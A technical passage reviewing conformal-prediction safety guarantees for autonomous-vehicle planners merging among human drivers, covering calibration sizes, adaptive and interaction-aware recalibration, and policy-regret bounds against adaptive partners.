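The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the human model. A poor model has larger errors and so gets a larger radius. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of drivers fail to notice the ego vehicle and accelerate, a risk that the Gaussian planner missed. A model that predicts every driver will hold speed is off by 16 metres for these drivers. A sample of 799 merges contains about eight of them, so with $\delta$ at 0.125 per cent the radius is almost certainly 16 metres, and the planner does not merge into a 15-metre gap. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the radius is too small to cover their errors, and about one merge in 100 ends in a collision, which is within the 5 per cent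 limit.

Using a single radius for every situation makes the regions larger than necessary around predictable drivers. Developers can instead divide each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty before sorting, so that the radius is larger for a hesitant driver than for a steady one. Coverage holds even if those estimates are poor, but the regions may then be too large to be useful.

### How many encounters calibration takes

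The rank $p$ cannot exceed $n$, so calibration needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ encounters. With fewer, the only valid radius is infinite.

| Acceptable failure probability | Limit for each region | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at one step | 5% | 19 |
| 5% over 40 steps | 0.125% | 799 |
| 0.1% over 40 steps | 0.0025% | 39,999 |
| One in a million at one step | 0.0001% | 999,999 |
| One in a million over 40 steps | 0.0000025% | 39,999,999 |

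The rows for 40 steps use the union bound, which a different score makes unnecessary. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) scales the errors so that later steps do not always dominate, then scores each encounter by its largest scaled error at any step. With one score per encounter, 19 encounters are again enough to keep the probability of a miss over the whole merge to 5 per cent.

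At these minimum sizes, the radius is the largest error in the sample, which varies greatly between samples. The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as future merges, but a developer has only one calibration set. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) point out in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* that coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 19 encounters, there is a 38 per cent chance that the radius covers less than 95 per cent of future merges, and a 14 per cent chance that it covers less than 90 per cent. With 1,999 encounters, coverage usually falls between 94 and 96 per cent. For a target failure rate of one in a million, even with 999,999 encounters there is still a 37 per cent chance that the true rate is above the target.

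### A planner with conformal regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put these radii into MPC, in work that first appeared in 2022. Before driving, they run the predictor on every calibration recording and compute a radius $C_{\tau|t}$ for the prediction made at step $t$ about step $\tau$. For a drive of $T$ steps, each radius has a failure limit of $\delta/T$. At each step of the drive, the controller predicts the other road users' positions $\hat Y_{\tau|t}$ and looks for a plan that satisfies

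$$c(x_\tau, \hat Y_{\tau|t}) \ge L\,C_{\tau|t}$$

at every step of the horizon. The function $c$ measures clearance and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant, which is 1 when $c$ is a distance minus a fixed safety margin.

Their Theorem 3 states that if the controller finds a valid plan at every step, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(c(x_t, Y_t) \ge 0 \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The next planned position is at least $C_{t+1|t}$ clear of the predicted one, so clearance can turn negative only if the one-step prediction error exceeds that radius. This has probability at most $\delta/T$ at each of the $T$ steps, so by a union bound, clearance stays nonnegative throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$.

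Only the one-step radii appear in this proof. In the merge, one step lasts 0.1 second, and an acceleration error of 2 m/s² moves the driver by one centimetre in that time. Radii of about a centimetre would therefore satisfy the theorem, but if a vehicle kept only that far away, a collision would become unavoidable well before it happened. Safety therefore depends on the theorem's assumption that a valid plan exists at every step. If that condition fails in a fraction $q$ of drives, the risk is at most $\delta + q$, and conformal prediction does not limit $q$. Lindemann and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when the far end of the forecast changes little from one step to the next, but a driver who changes from yielding to accelerating breaks it. They also assume that the ego vehicle's actions do not alter how anyone else moves.

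Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the predictor was a long short-term memory network, an older design than today's traffic models, and it predicted only pedestrians' movements. In the first experiment, with three simulated pedestrians, the prediction regions were supposed to contain the whole path in 95 per cent of cases and did so in 498 of 500, because the union bound had made them larger than necessary. Replanning lowered the average value of the cost function for a drive from 414 to 367, compared with following the initial plan to the end.

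The second experiment used the driving simulator CARLA, with four pedestrians walking to random goals at an intersection. The researchers used 1,000 recordings for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car planned twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps, but the researchers divided the 5 per cent limit by 30 because they had little calibration data. The union bound over the full drive is therefore 10 per cent. They had enough calibration recordings to divide by 60, which requires 1,199, but the radius would then have been the largest error in the calibration set instead of the second largest.

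They made two further changes that the theorem does not cover. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the drive, and they let the controller violate the clearance constraint for a penalty so that it always had a plan. The car broke the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs. A controller with a true violation rate of 4.7 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that well, so the result only just supports the 5 per cent limit.

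The same radii can also be used to correct an existing learned controller. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, trained a network to follow a learned controller while avoiding the regions these radii define, and cut its collisions in simulation by 80 per cent. But training only penalised entering the regions, so the network isn't guaranteed to avoid them on the road.

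### What an average over encounters can hide

Coverage of 95 per cent is an average over encounters, so the region can be less reliable in a particular one. If 5 per cent of drivers are aggressive, a radius that always fails for them and never for anyone else still has exactly 95 per cent coverage.

The prediction region can fail more often in the situations the ego vehicle chooses to enter. Suppose the human model predicts yielding in half of all merges, and its errors exceed the radius in 4 per cent of merges, always because it wrongly predicted yielding. Coverage over all merges is 96 per cent, but the ego vehicle merges ahead only when the model predicts yielding, so the region fails in 8 per cent of the merges the vehicle attempts.

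Choosing between candidate plans can add a second bias when developers calibrate the plans' estimated clearance. Suppose 15 candidates have the same true clearance, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one metre. On average, the plan that looks safest will have 1.7 metres less clearance than estimated. Candidates usually share a forecast, so their errors are correlated and the real effect is probably smaller, but a correction calibrated on randomly chosen plans would still be too small for the plan the vehicle drives. With a fixed forecast, the choice of plan adds no such bias, because it doesn't affect whether the predicted region contains the driver.

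Recorded data also contain fewer independent examples than planning windows. A planner that replans every 0.1 second produces 799 planning windows in 80 seconds, perhaps all behind the same driver. These windows overlap and share that driver's habits, so they are not exchangeable with a window from a new encounter. Contreras and colleagues calibrate on one random point from each recorded path and train their networks on the other points. The training data therefore include the neighbours of every calibration point, but would not include any points from a new pedestrian's path.

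### Calibrating whole drives and the chosen plan

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, address both the overlap and the choice of plan. Their paper, from August 2026, calibrates the complete procedure that turns what the vehicle has observed into one chosen plan. For each planning window $w$ in recorded drive $j$, they let the planner choose. They then compare its estimated clearance $\hat m_{j,w}$ with the clearance $m_{j,w}$ that the chosen plan would have had, given how the other road users moved. The worst overestimate becomes the score for the whole drive:

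$$S_j = \max_w \big(\hat m_{j,w} - m_{j,w}\big)$$

Ranking these scores as before gives a correction $\hat q$, which the vehicle subtracts from every later estimate. If drives are exchangeable, then with probability at least $1-\eta$, the actual clearance of every chosen plan in a new drive is at least its corrected estimate. Windows within a drive can depend on each other in any way, because each drive counts as a single data point. The scores already account for any overestimate of clearance that comes from picking the plan that looks best. Developers must fix the whole procedure before calibration, including what the vehicle does when it finds no good plan, and any later change requires a new calibration.

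Chang and Ahmed tested this on 300 drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore in nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic, using half for calibration and half for testing. As in the merge, the planner chose among 15 candidate plans, each covering 4 seconds in steps of 0.1 second. It estimated clearance either from a single predicted future or from the CVaR, here the average clearance over the worst 10 per cent of sampled futures. A plan received a certificate if its corrected clearance was zero or more.

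| Clearance estimate | Target coverage | Correction | Observed coverage | Plans certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single future | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The CVaR estimate was already pessimistic and needed almost no correction. Calibration makes either estimate valid, but a better estimate lets the vehicle certify many more plans.

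The 90 per cent guarantee limits the probability that a plan is both certified and unsafe to 10 per cent. The rate of unsafe plans among certified ones could be higher, up to 14.6 per cent in the first row. The experiment produced far fewer, with one unsafe certified plan in 150 drives for the single future and three for the CVaR estimate. However, each drive supplied only one planning window, so the experiment never used the maximum overestimate across a drive. A full drive contains thousands of windows, and covering the worst overestimate among them would probably require a much larger correction.

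The clearances are also calculated from the paths other road users took around the recorded car, which may have driven differently from the chosen plan. Chang and Ahmed ran a related but uncalibrated rule in 50 simulated scenarios in which the vehicle drove its own plans. The rule kept the original planner's choice in 93 per cent of windows and did not change the collision figures. They claim no conformal guarantee for it.

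### Adjusting the radius during the drive

Adaptive conformal prediction gives up exchangeability and corrects the radius as errors arrive. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the target failure rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate used to pick the radius at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a learning rate. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the last region missed and 0 if it did not. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0095, which enlarges the next region, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss.

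Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the guarantee. The average of the $e_t$ equals $\delta + (\delta_0 - \delta_T)/(\gamma T)$. Once $\delta_t$ falls to zero or below, the region includes everything the other road user could do, so it cannot miss and $\delta_t$ rises again. It therefore never falls below $-\gamma$, and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t e_t \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\delta_0 + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

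This holds for any sequence of behaviour, even if drivers change their minds. With the numbers above and $\delta_0 = 0.05$, the average miss rate is at most 5.06 per cent over 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. Over the 40 steps of a merge, the bound is 20 per cent, which allows eight misses that could all fall in the same critical second. The long-run guarantee is also weak, because a method that returned the whole road 19 times out of 20 and an empty region the other time would meet it.

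The guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. The method also adapts the radii for later steps, but the vehicle can't check a 4-second forecast until 4 seconds later, when the merge is over.

A higher learning rate tightens the bound but makes the regions jump in size, which can leave the planner without a valid plan. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee 1,000 times for each setting. At a 5 per cent failure limit, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever it had a valid plan, and its average closest distance was about a third smaller than with a Gaussian forecast. But it had a valid plan in only 81 per cent of runs, compared with 98 per cent with the Gaussian forecast.

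Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, apply a similar update to human-driven cars. They calibrate intervals for each driver's acceleration and steering, then compute every position the car could reach with those actions. They present the result as a probability for the next forecast, but a bound on the average error rate does not imply one. To limit the total risk from several cars, they assume that the drivers act independently given the past. This assumption gains very little, since with five cars and a 5 per cent limit it allows 1.02 per cent per car, compared with 1 per cent under the union bound, which does not require it.

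Regions can also grow because of prediction errors that are irrelevant to the vehicle's plan. In conformal decision theory, Lekeufack and colleagues apply the same kind of update directly to the planner's caution, so a wrong prediction matters only if it affects the loss. They compared the two approaches on one recorded scene of a robot crossing a crowded plaza. With adaptive regions, the robot took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three learning rates. When the predictor was wrong about a distant pedestrian, the regions grew until they blocked the robot. People sometimes walked into it while it stood still, because recorded pedestrians could not step around it as real people would. With the caution update, the robot took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of four learning rates.

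They also describe a version that chooses one level of caution from recorded data and limits the expected loss in a new, exchangeable case. For a limit of 5 per cent, it again needs at least 19 cases. It also requires the losses that would have occurred at other levels of caution, but a recording of human drivers cannot show how they would have reacted to a bolder or more timid car.

### Traffic that differs from the recordings

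A radius calibrated in one place may be wrong in another. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single-future estimate was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. Each city had only 50 calibration drives, so some of that difference may be chance. Weather, traffic density and local habits can change the prediction errors, and so can the ego vehicle if drivers react to it.

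A 2024 method by Contreras and colleagues detects unfamiliar behaviour by running ten small neural networks and measuring how much their predictions disagree. When the disagreement exceeds a calibrated threshold, the car ignores the forecast and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens in ordinary situations, but it doesn't guarantee that it will happen in unfamiliar ones, because the networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

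They tested the method with pedestrians who behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car. The detector recognised this behaviour 91.3 per cent of the time, and its false alarm rate was 4.4 per cent, against a target of 4 per cent. In 20 simulations, the car avoided every collision, while the planner by Lindemann and colleagues did not. With ordinary pedestrians, both methods got the car past the crossing in 60 per cent of runs. A car that always used the cautious fallback was also safe but consistently failed to reach its goal.

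The detector was less selective with Trajectron++, the larger predictor. It flagged 91.7 per cent of the paths with altered behaviour but also 13.9 per cent of 6,230 ordinary ones. The target of about 4 per cent applied to single moments, but a single alarm flagged the whole path.

In February 2026, Rahaman and colleagues proposed a method that instead recalibrates for current conditions. The vehicle measures an indicator of how people are behaving, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, which learns to generate data resembling its training examples, then produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions, and the planner computes a radius from them. Because the synthetic errors only approximate real ones, the planner adds a margin that depends on $r$, an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions.

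The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users and ten environments, five of which the diffusion model had not seen in training. The target was 90 per cent coverage. With radii from the original conditions, as in the 2022 planner, the vehicle often broke the safety limit when it did not replan. Replanning reduced the collisions. Using synthetic errors without the extra margin still allowed violations. With the margin, coverage met the target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. However, the shifts were mild. The sideways position of the other road users' goals differed by 0.03 between neighbouring environments, while the lanes were one unit apart. Computation took up to half a second per cycle for 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, compared with a simulation step of 0.125 seconds.

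The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of $r$, which the researchers say cannot be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made under the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions in their data. In their tests, they measure distance so that, apart from scaling, each error can grow by at most $r$. If 1 per cent of drivers in a new town accelerate without looking and the synthetic data contain none of them, $r$ has to be nearly as large as the 16-metre error those drivers cause. If $r$ is estimated from 50 local recordings, those recordings would include none of these drivers about 60 per cent of the time. Generating a million synthetic errors would not help, because the generator's training data contain no such drivers.

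## Guarantees when human drivers react to the vehicle

Traffic can differ from the recordings because the town is new or because the vehicle's planner has changed. The second case is called interaction-driven shift. Developers calibrate a safety margin on merges driven by one planner, but the margin then changes the planner, which merges into different gaps or at different moments. If drivers respond to these changes, as they did in the simulator study by Broaddus and colleagues, the human model's errors change and the calibration no longer applies. Recalibrating produces a new margin, which changes the planner again.

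### When repeated recalibration settles

Suppose that when the ego vehicle drives with a margin of $r$ metres, people react in a way that makes the next calibration give a margin of $a + br$ metres. The number $b$ measures this feedback. It is positive if, for example, a larger margin makes the ego vehicle hesitate and drivers respond to hesitation in many different ways.

With $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, a vehicle that starts with no margin gets 3 metres from the first calibration, then 4.5, then 5.25. The margins approach $a/(1-b) = 6$ metres, where calibration returns the margin already in use. With $b = 1.2$, the first four margins are 3, 6.6, 10.9 and 16.1 metres. The fourth is longer than the 15-metre gap, and later margins keep growing.

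Even when the margins converge, earlier rounds may be unsafe. The vehicle that drives with a 3-metre margin needs a margin of 4.5 metres. Starting from a cautious 12 metres avoids this, because each new margin (9, then 7.5) is larger than the drivers' behaviour requires.

A cautious start doesn't help if $b$ is negative, which is also plausible. A vehicle with a large margin enters only wide gaps, where drivers hardly need to react and are easy to predict, so the next margin is small. With $a = 9$ and $b = -0.5$, the margin still settles at 6 metres, but starting at 12 metres leads to a margin of 3 in the next round, when the vehicle needs 7.5. If $b$ is below −1, the swings in the margin grow each round. Moving only halfway to each new margin would make the margins converge when $b = -1.5$, but no amount of smoothing does so when $b$ is above 1.

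### Recalibrating until the margin stops changing

Two papers from November 2025 address this circularity. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until the margins barely change between rounds. In each round, the vehicle drives with its current margins, collects new encounters and computes a new conformal margin for each step of the horizon. It then adjusts its current margins most of the way towards the new ones.

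They don't model how an individual driver reacts. Instead, they assume limits on two sensitivities. Changing the margins by one unit shifts the distribution of everyone's paths by a Wasserstein distance of at most $L_{\text{MPC}}$, and shifting that distribution by one unit changes the calibrated margins by at most $L_{\text{CP}}$. The product of the two limits the size of $b$. Their Theorem 5 states that if

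$$L_{\text{MPC}} \cdot L_{\text{CP}} < 1$$

then each round brings any two starting distributions closer together, so the process converges to a single fixed point. The margins have their stated coverage there, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the rounds before it.

Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is reasonable if every driver's path shifts by a similar small amount, but the Wasserstein distance in the theorem is an average. Suppose the human model is off by 16 metres for 5.1 per cent of drivers and by 1 metre for the rest, so the radius for 95 per cent coverage is 16 metres. If 0.2 per cent of drivers move from the first group to the second, the average shift is 3 centimetres, but the radius drops by 15 metres, which is 500 times as much. $L_{\text{MPC}}$ has a similar problem, because a slightly larger margin can make the ego vehicle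 merge behind instead of ahead.

The experiments used two or three simulated vehicles crossing a circular area, each with its own MPC planner. Only the ego vehicle used conformal margins in the two-vehicle test, while all three vehicles did in the three-vehicle test. A "miss" means that a prediction region failed to contain the other vehicle.

| Test and method | Misses | Target | Collisions | Success |
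|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | – | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 15% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 12.4% | 15% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 15% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | – | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 10% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated | 11.0% | 10% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 10% | 0% | 97% |

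A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so a developer can't assume the direction of the shift. The paper's headline improvement of 9.6 per cent is a relative increase in the success rate, from 88.5 to 97 per cent. The version that achieved this also retrained the predictor in every round. Recalibration alone didn't raise the success rate with three vehicles and slightly missed its coverage target.

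The two-vehicle rounds look like the case with negative $b$. The first margins were too large and missed only 0.2 per cent of the time. The next were too small and missed 16.6 per cent of the time, with collisions in 6.5 per cent of runs, before the process settled. With three vehicles, the process met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to oscillate again, especially with little smoothing. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of a stable fixed point. The method also begins by driving without any margin, which caused collisions in 42.5 per cent of the two-vehicle runs, so developers would need a safer starting point on a real road.

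### Carrying a guarantee from one planner to the next

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) offers a guarantee for every round. It uses a more detailed model of the human response, in which a person's next state depends on their current state, the ego vehicle's state and action, and random intentions. The model assumes that none of these effects is too steep. If the planned actions change by at most one unit at each step, the path of the same person with the same intentions moves by at most $\beta_T$. A second constant, $L_U$, limits how much the planned actions change per metre of change in the safety radius. The product $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$ therefore limits how far a path can shift per metre of change in the radius.

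Let $r_j$ be the radius used in round $j$ and $q_j$ the radius that calibration on that round's data gives. The next radius must cover $q_j$ plus the largest shift that the update itself could cause:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

If $\kappa < 1$ and the calibrated radius is no larger than the current one, the smallest solution is a weighted average of the two:

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

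If the calibrated radius is larger, the solution is $(q_j - \kappa r_j)/(1-\kappa)$, which exceeds $q_j$ to allow for the drivers' reaction to the increase.

In the toy case with $a = 9$ and $b = -0.5$, a developer who knows only that the feedback is no stronger than $\kappa = 0.6$ would get these radii in metres:

| Round | Plain recalibration: used | Needed | With the correction: used | Needed |
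|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 6.02 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Theorem 1 guarantees that each new radius covers the person's whole path with probability at least $1-\alpha$, unless the previous round's calibration data were unrepresentative. The probability of unrepresentative data is at most $\delta$. If the planner finds a valid plan with that radius, the plan is safe with the same probability as the radius covers the path. Because $\delta$ applies to every update, the chance that at least one radius is too small could reach 64 per cent over 20 updates, if $\delta$ is 5 per cent and failures are independent.

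Each round is safe as long as $\kappa$ is valid, but Theorem 3 also needs $\kappa < 1/3$ to prove that the radius converges. When the current radius is too small, the update can overshoot the fixed point by up to $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the original error, and this factor is below 1 only when $\kappa < 1/3$. If calibration is exact, any $\kappa$ below 1 is enough, because a radius above the fixed point shrinks towards it, and a radius below it reaches or passes it in one round and then shrinks. Sampling errors can repeatedly push the radius below the fixed point, and the proof uses the stricter condition to stop those errors from building up.

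In the first experiment, a simulated car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the predictor assumes the pedestrian ignores the car. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90 per cent. With the correction, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. Without it, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering. The overshoot in the table probably explains this drop. When the car keeps far away, the pedestrian walks almost as predicted, so the next radius is tiny, and the car then comes close enough to make the pedestrian move aside. When the radii were calibrated only once, they settled at about 0.54, with coverage near zero.

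In the second experiment, a drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, although $\kappa$ was set at 0.6, too high for the convergence theorem to apply. Every method, including those without the correction, avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to avoid them during training. The experiment therefore supports the claim about efficiency but hardly tests safety.

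### The constants a real road would require

A developer would need $\beta_T$ and $L_U$, or a trustworthy upper limit on their product. Suppose the driver in the merge changes acceleration by 0.1 m/s² for every metre of change in the gap. If the ego vehicle accelerates by an extra 1 m/s² for 4 seconds, it ends up 8 metres further ahead, and the driver about 1 metre further ahead. The paper's formula for $\beta_T$ allows about 14 metres, because it multiplies worst cases over all 40 steps.

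To open the gap by one more metre in 4 seconds, the ego vehicle needs another 0.125 m/s², so $L_U$ is about 0.125. With the actual response, $\kappa$ is roughly 0.13, well below one third. The formula gives a $\kappa$ of 1.75, and when $\kappa$ is above 1, the update rule has no valid solution if the radius needs to grow.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative, and suggest estimating the constants from the largest changes seen across a grid of radii. This requires driving among people while using radii that may not yet be safe. $\beta_T$ is also hard to measure on the road, because it compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two plans, and a road test can't replay the person as a simulator can. If a slight difference in the ego vehicle's speed decides whether a driver yields or accelerates, the two paths end 16 metres apart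 and no useful $\beta_T$ exists.

The guarantee also needs fresh data after each update. To certify a failure rate of $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the paper's calibration needs more than $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ runs. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent, that is about 600 runs for an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent and 1.5 million for an $\alpha$ of 0.1 per cent. All of these runs must repeat the same scenario and follow the same plan, without replanning. The first radius must also be safe before any updates. The paper suggests choosing one large enough for any permitted plan, but in a 15-metre gap the vehicle would then probably have to join behind.

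Later work extends the approach to systems whose sensitivities are easier to analyse. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to errors in a model of the controlled system itself. The paper gives an example in which the policy used for calibration is always safe, but a controller that uses the resulting margin can leave the safe region. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) guarantees coverage after each update for teams of cooperating robots. The designers of these teams choose how every robot responds, which they could not do with human drivers.

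### Simulating the response before acting

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use simulation instead of experiments on real people between planner updates. Their robot makes a plan, simulates how the people around it would react, calibrates its predictor on those reactions and plans again with the new radii. It can repeat this several times before it moves. The simulated people follow ORCA, a standard rule by which each agent adjusts its velocity to avoid the others.

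The theorem applies only if the loop converges, meaning that the last two plans induce the same human behaviour. The vehicle then keeps clear of all $N$ people over $T_{\text{pred}}$ steps with probability at least $1 - \alpha N T_{\text{pred}}$. In the main experiment, with 10 people, 5 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is $-1.5$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would need $\alpha = 0.001$.

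In 100 test runs, the regions contained a person's whole predicted path 93 per cent of the time. Radii calibrated beforehand on people without a robot did so 85 per cent of the time. Both figures exceed the 75 per cent target, and the success rates were 98 and 99 per cent. Ignoring the robot's influence therefore did little harm in this test. One round of simulation worked about as well as three or ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using ORCA for both the simulated reactions and the people in the tests, and they expect to need more rounds with real people.

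However, more rounds would not correct a wrong simulator. If the simulated drivers always yield to a merging car, the loop can converge to a radius that is too small for real drivers who accelerate. The method replaces the unknown constants with a human model that has to predict how drivers react to untried plans, which is the problem calibration was supposed to solve.

### Policy regret

Regret bounds have a similar blind spot if, like the 2025 bound by Wang and colleagues, they hold the driver's actions fixed.

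Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to avoid this problem. Let the loss $f_t$ in encounter $t$ depend on all the vehicle's choices so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Ordinary regret replaces only the current choice with an alternative $y$ and leaves the history as it was:

$$\max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\big]$$

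Policy regret replaces the whole history:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

If the vehicle chooses at random, both definitions use the expected loss. They agree when other people's behaviour doesn't depend on the vehicle's past choices.

Suppose the ego vehicle uses the same slip road every day and the regular drivers there learn from its last merge. They yield if it merged ahead last time and accelerate otherwise, including at the first encounter. A vehicle that always joins behind earns 84 each time. Since the drivers always accelerate, merging ahead would have earned 78 on any given day, so ordinary regret is zero. But a vehicle that always merged ahead would earn 78 once and 90 from then on. Over 100 merges, policy regret is $78 + 99 \times 90 - 100 \times 84 = 588$.

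The drivers' actions in the data make joining behind look correct every day. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm can even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking responses that make the alternatives look bad. An algorithm can't achieve low policy regret this way, but policy regret is still a measure of performance. In this example it favours a vehicle that trains people to get out of its way, and the values don't include the burden on those people.

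No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the algorithm's first choice. Any algorithm makes some first choice $y$ with a positive probability $p$. If the opponent punishes $y$ with a loss of 1 in every later round, the expected policy regret over $T$ rounds grows like $pT$, while ordinary regret stays at zero. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends this construction to encounters with changing states, such as the positions and speeds of two cars.

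### Drivers with short memories

Better guarantees are possible if drivers respond only to the last $m$ encounters. Arora and colleagues make the algorithm keep each choice for a batch of $\tau$ encounters and learn only from the batch's average. After the first $m$ encounters in a batch, drivers respond only to the current choice, so the remaining encounters show its true value.

In the slip-road example, a single trial of merging ahead earns 78 and looks worse than joining behind. A trial of ten merges averages 88.8 and reveals the better policy. If the original algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

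$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the misleading start of each batch, but leave fewer batches to learn from. For a standard algorithm choosing among a fixed number of options, the best batch length gives a bound that grows like $(m+1)T^{2/3}$. With two options, $m = 1$ and losses between 0 and 1, the main term corresponds to an average policy regret of 0.43 after 1,000 encounters and 0.043 after a million.

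An individual driver may never meet the same vehicle twice, so the relevant memory is probably that of a local population that learns how a fleet behaves. If people remember for a month and the fleet makes 100,000 merges a month, the memory length $m$ is 100,000 merges. Each batch would have to last longer than a month, and the fleet would need many batches to learn.

### Partners who keep adapting

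In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) ask whether having a forgiving partner is enough to guarantee a learner low adaptive regret. Adaptive regret is how much higher the learner's long-run average payoff would have been if it had followed the best of a set of fixed strategies from the start.

A vehicle can't guarantee zero adaptive regret if a single action can make a driver stop cooperating permanently. For example, one kind of driver might cooperate until the first time the vehicle fails to merge ahead, and another until the first time it fails to join behind. If cooperation is worth 2 and non-cooperation is worth 1, a vehicle that doesn't know which kind of driver it faces can guarantee no more than 1.5 on average.

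Loftin and Oliehoek therefore assume that the partner is "open-ended". Whatever has happened before, a learner that commits to one fixed strategy for good will eventually get the same average payoff from it. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that this still isn't enough. In a game where both sides choose among $N \ge 3$ options and earn 1 if they match, every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner against which its adaptive regret is at least about

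$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

This is 0.06 for three options and 0.32 for ten, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof constructs a partner whose strategy depends on how the algorithm behaves. If the algorithm eventually settles on one option, the partner chooses at random until the algorithm has probably settled. From then on, the partner matches only the option that the algorithm was least likely to settle on, so the algorithm usually never detects the change. If the algorithm keeps exploring, the partner predicts how long each trial will last and starts to cooperate only after that. Longer trials would have led to cooperation, but each one ends slightly too early. If the algorithm may do either, one of these two partners causes enough regret to prove the theorem.

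A real driver doesn't know the planner's code and has no reason to thwart it in this way. The constructed partner may be impossible to compute when the algorithm sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't. The paper leaves open whether a computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all forgiving partners, but it doesn't show that learning about human drivers is impossible.

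The theorem does not apply if we assume that trials of some fixed length are long enough to reveal a strategy's long-run payoff, whatever happened before. Drivers who remember only a fixed number of past actions satisfy this assumption. One earlier algorithm also works when the required trial length grows with the history length $t$, provided it grows more slowly than $t^{1/4}$.

Even simple learners can violate this assumption. In fictitious play, drivers respond to the average of all the fleet's past actions. If the fleet has joined behind 1,000 times, these drivers will keep expecting that until it has merged ahead more than 1,000 times, and a shorter trial would suggest that merging ahead never works. The required trial length grows in proportion to the length of the history, which is too fast for the known guarantees to apply.

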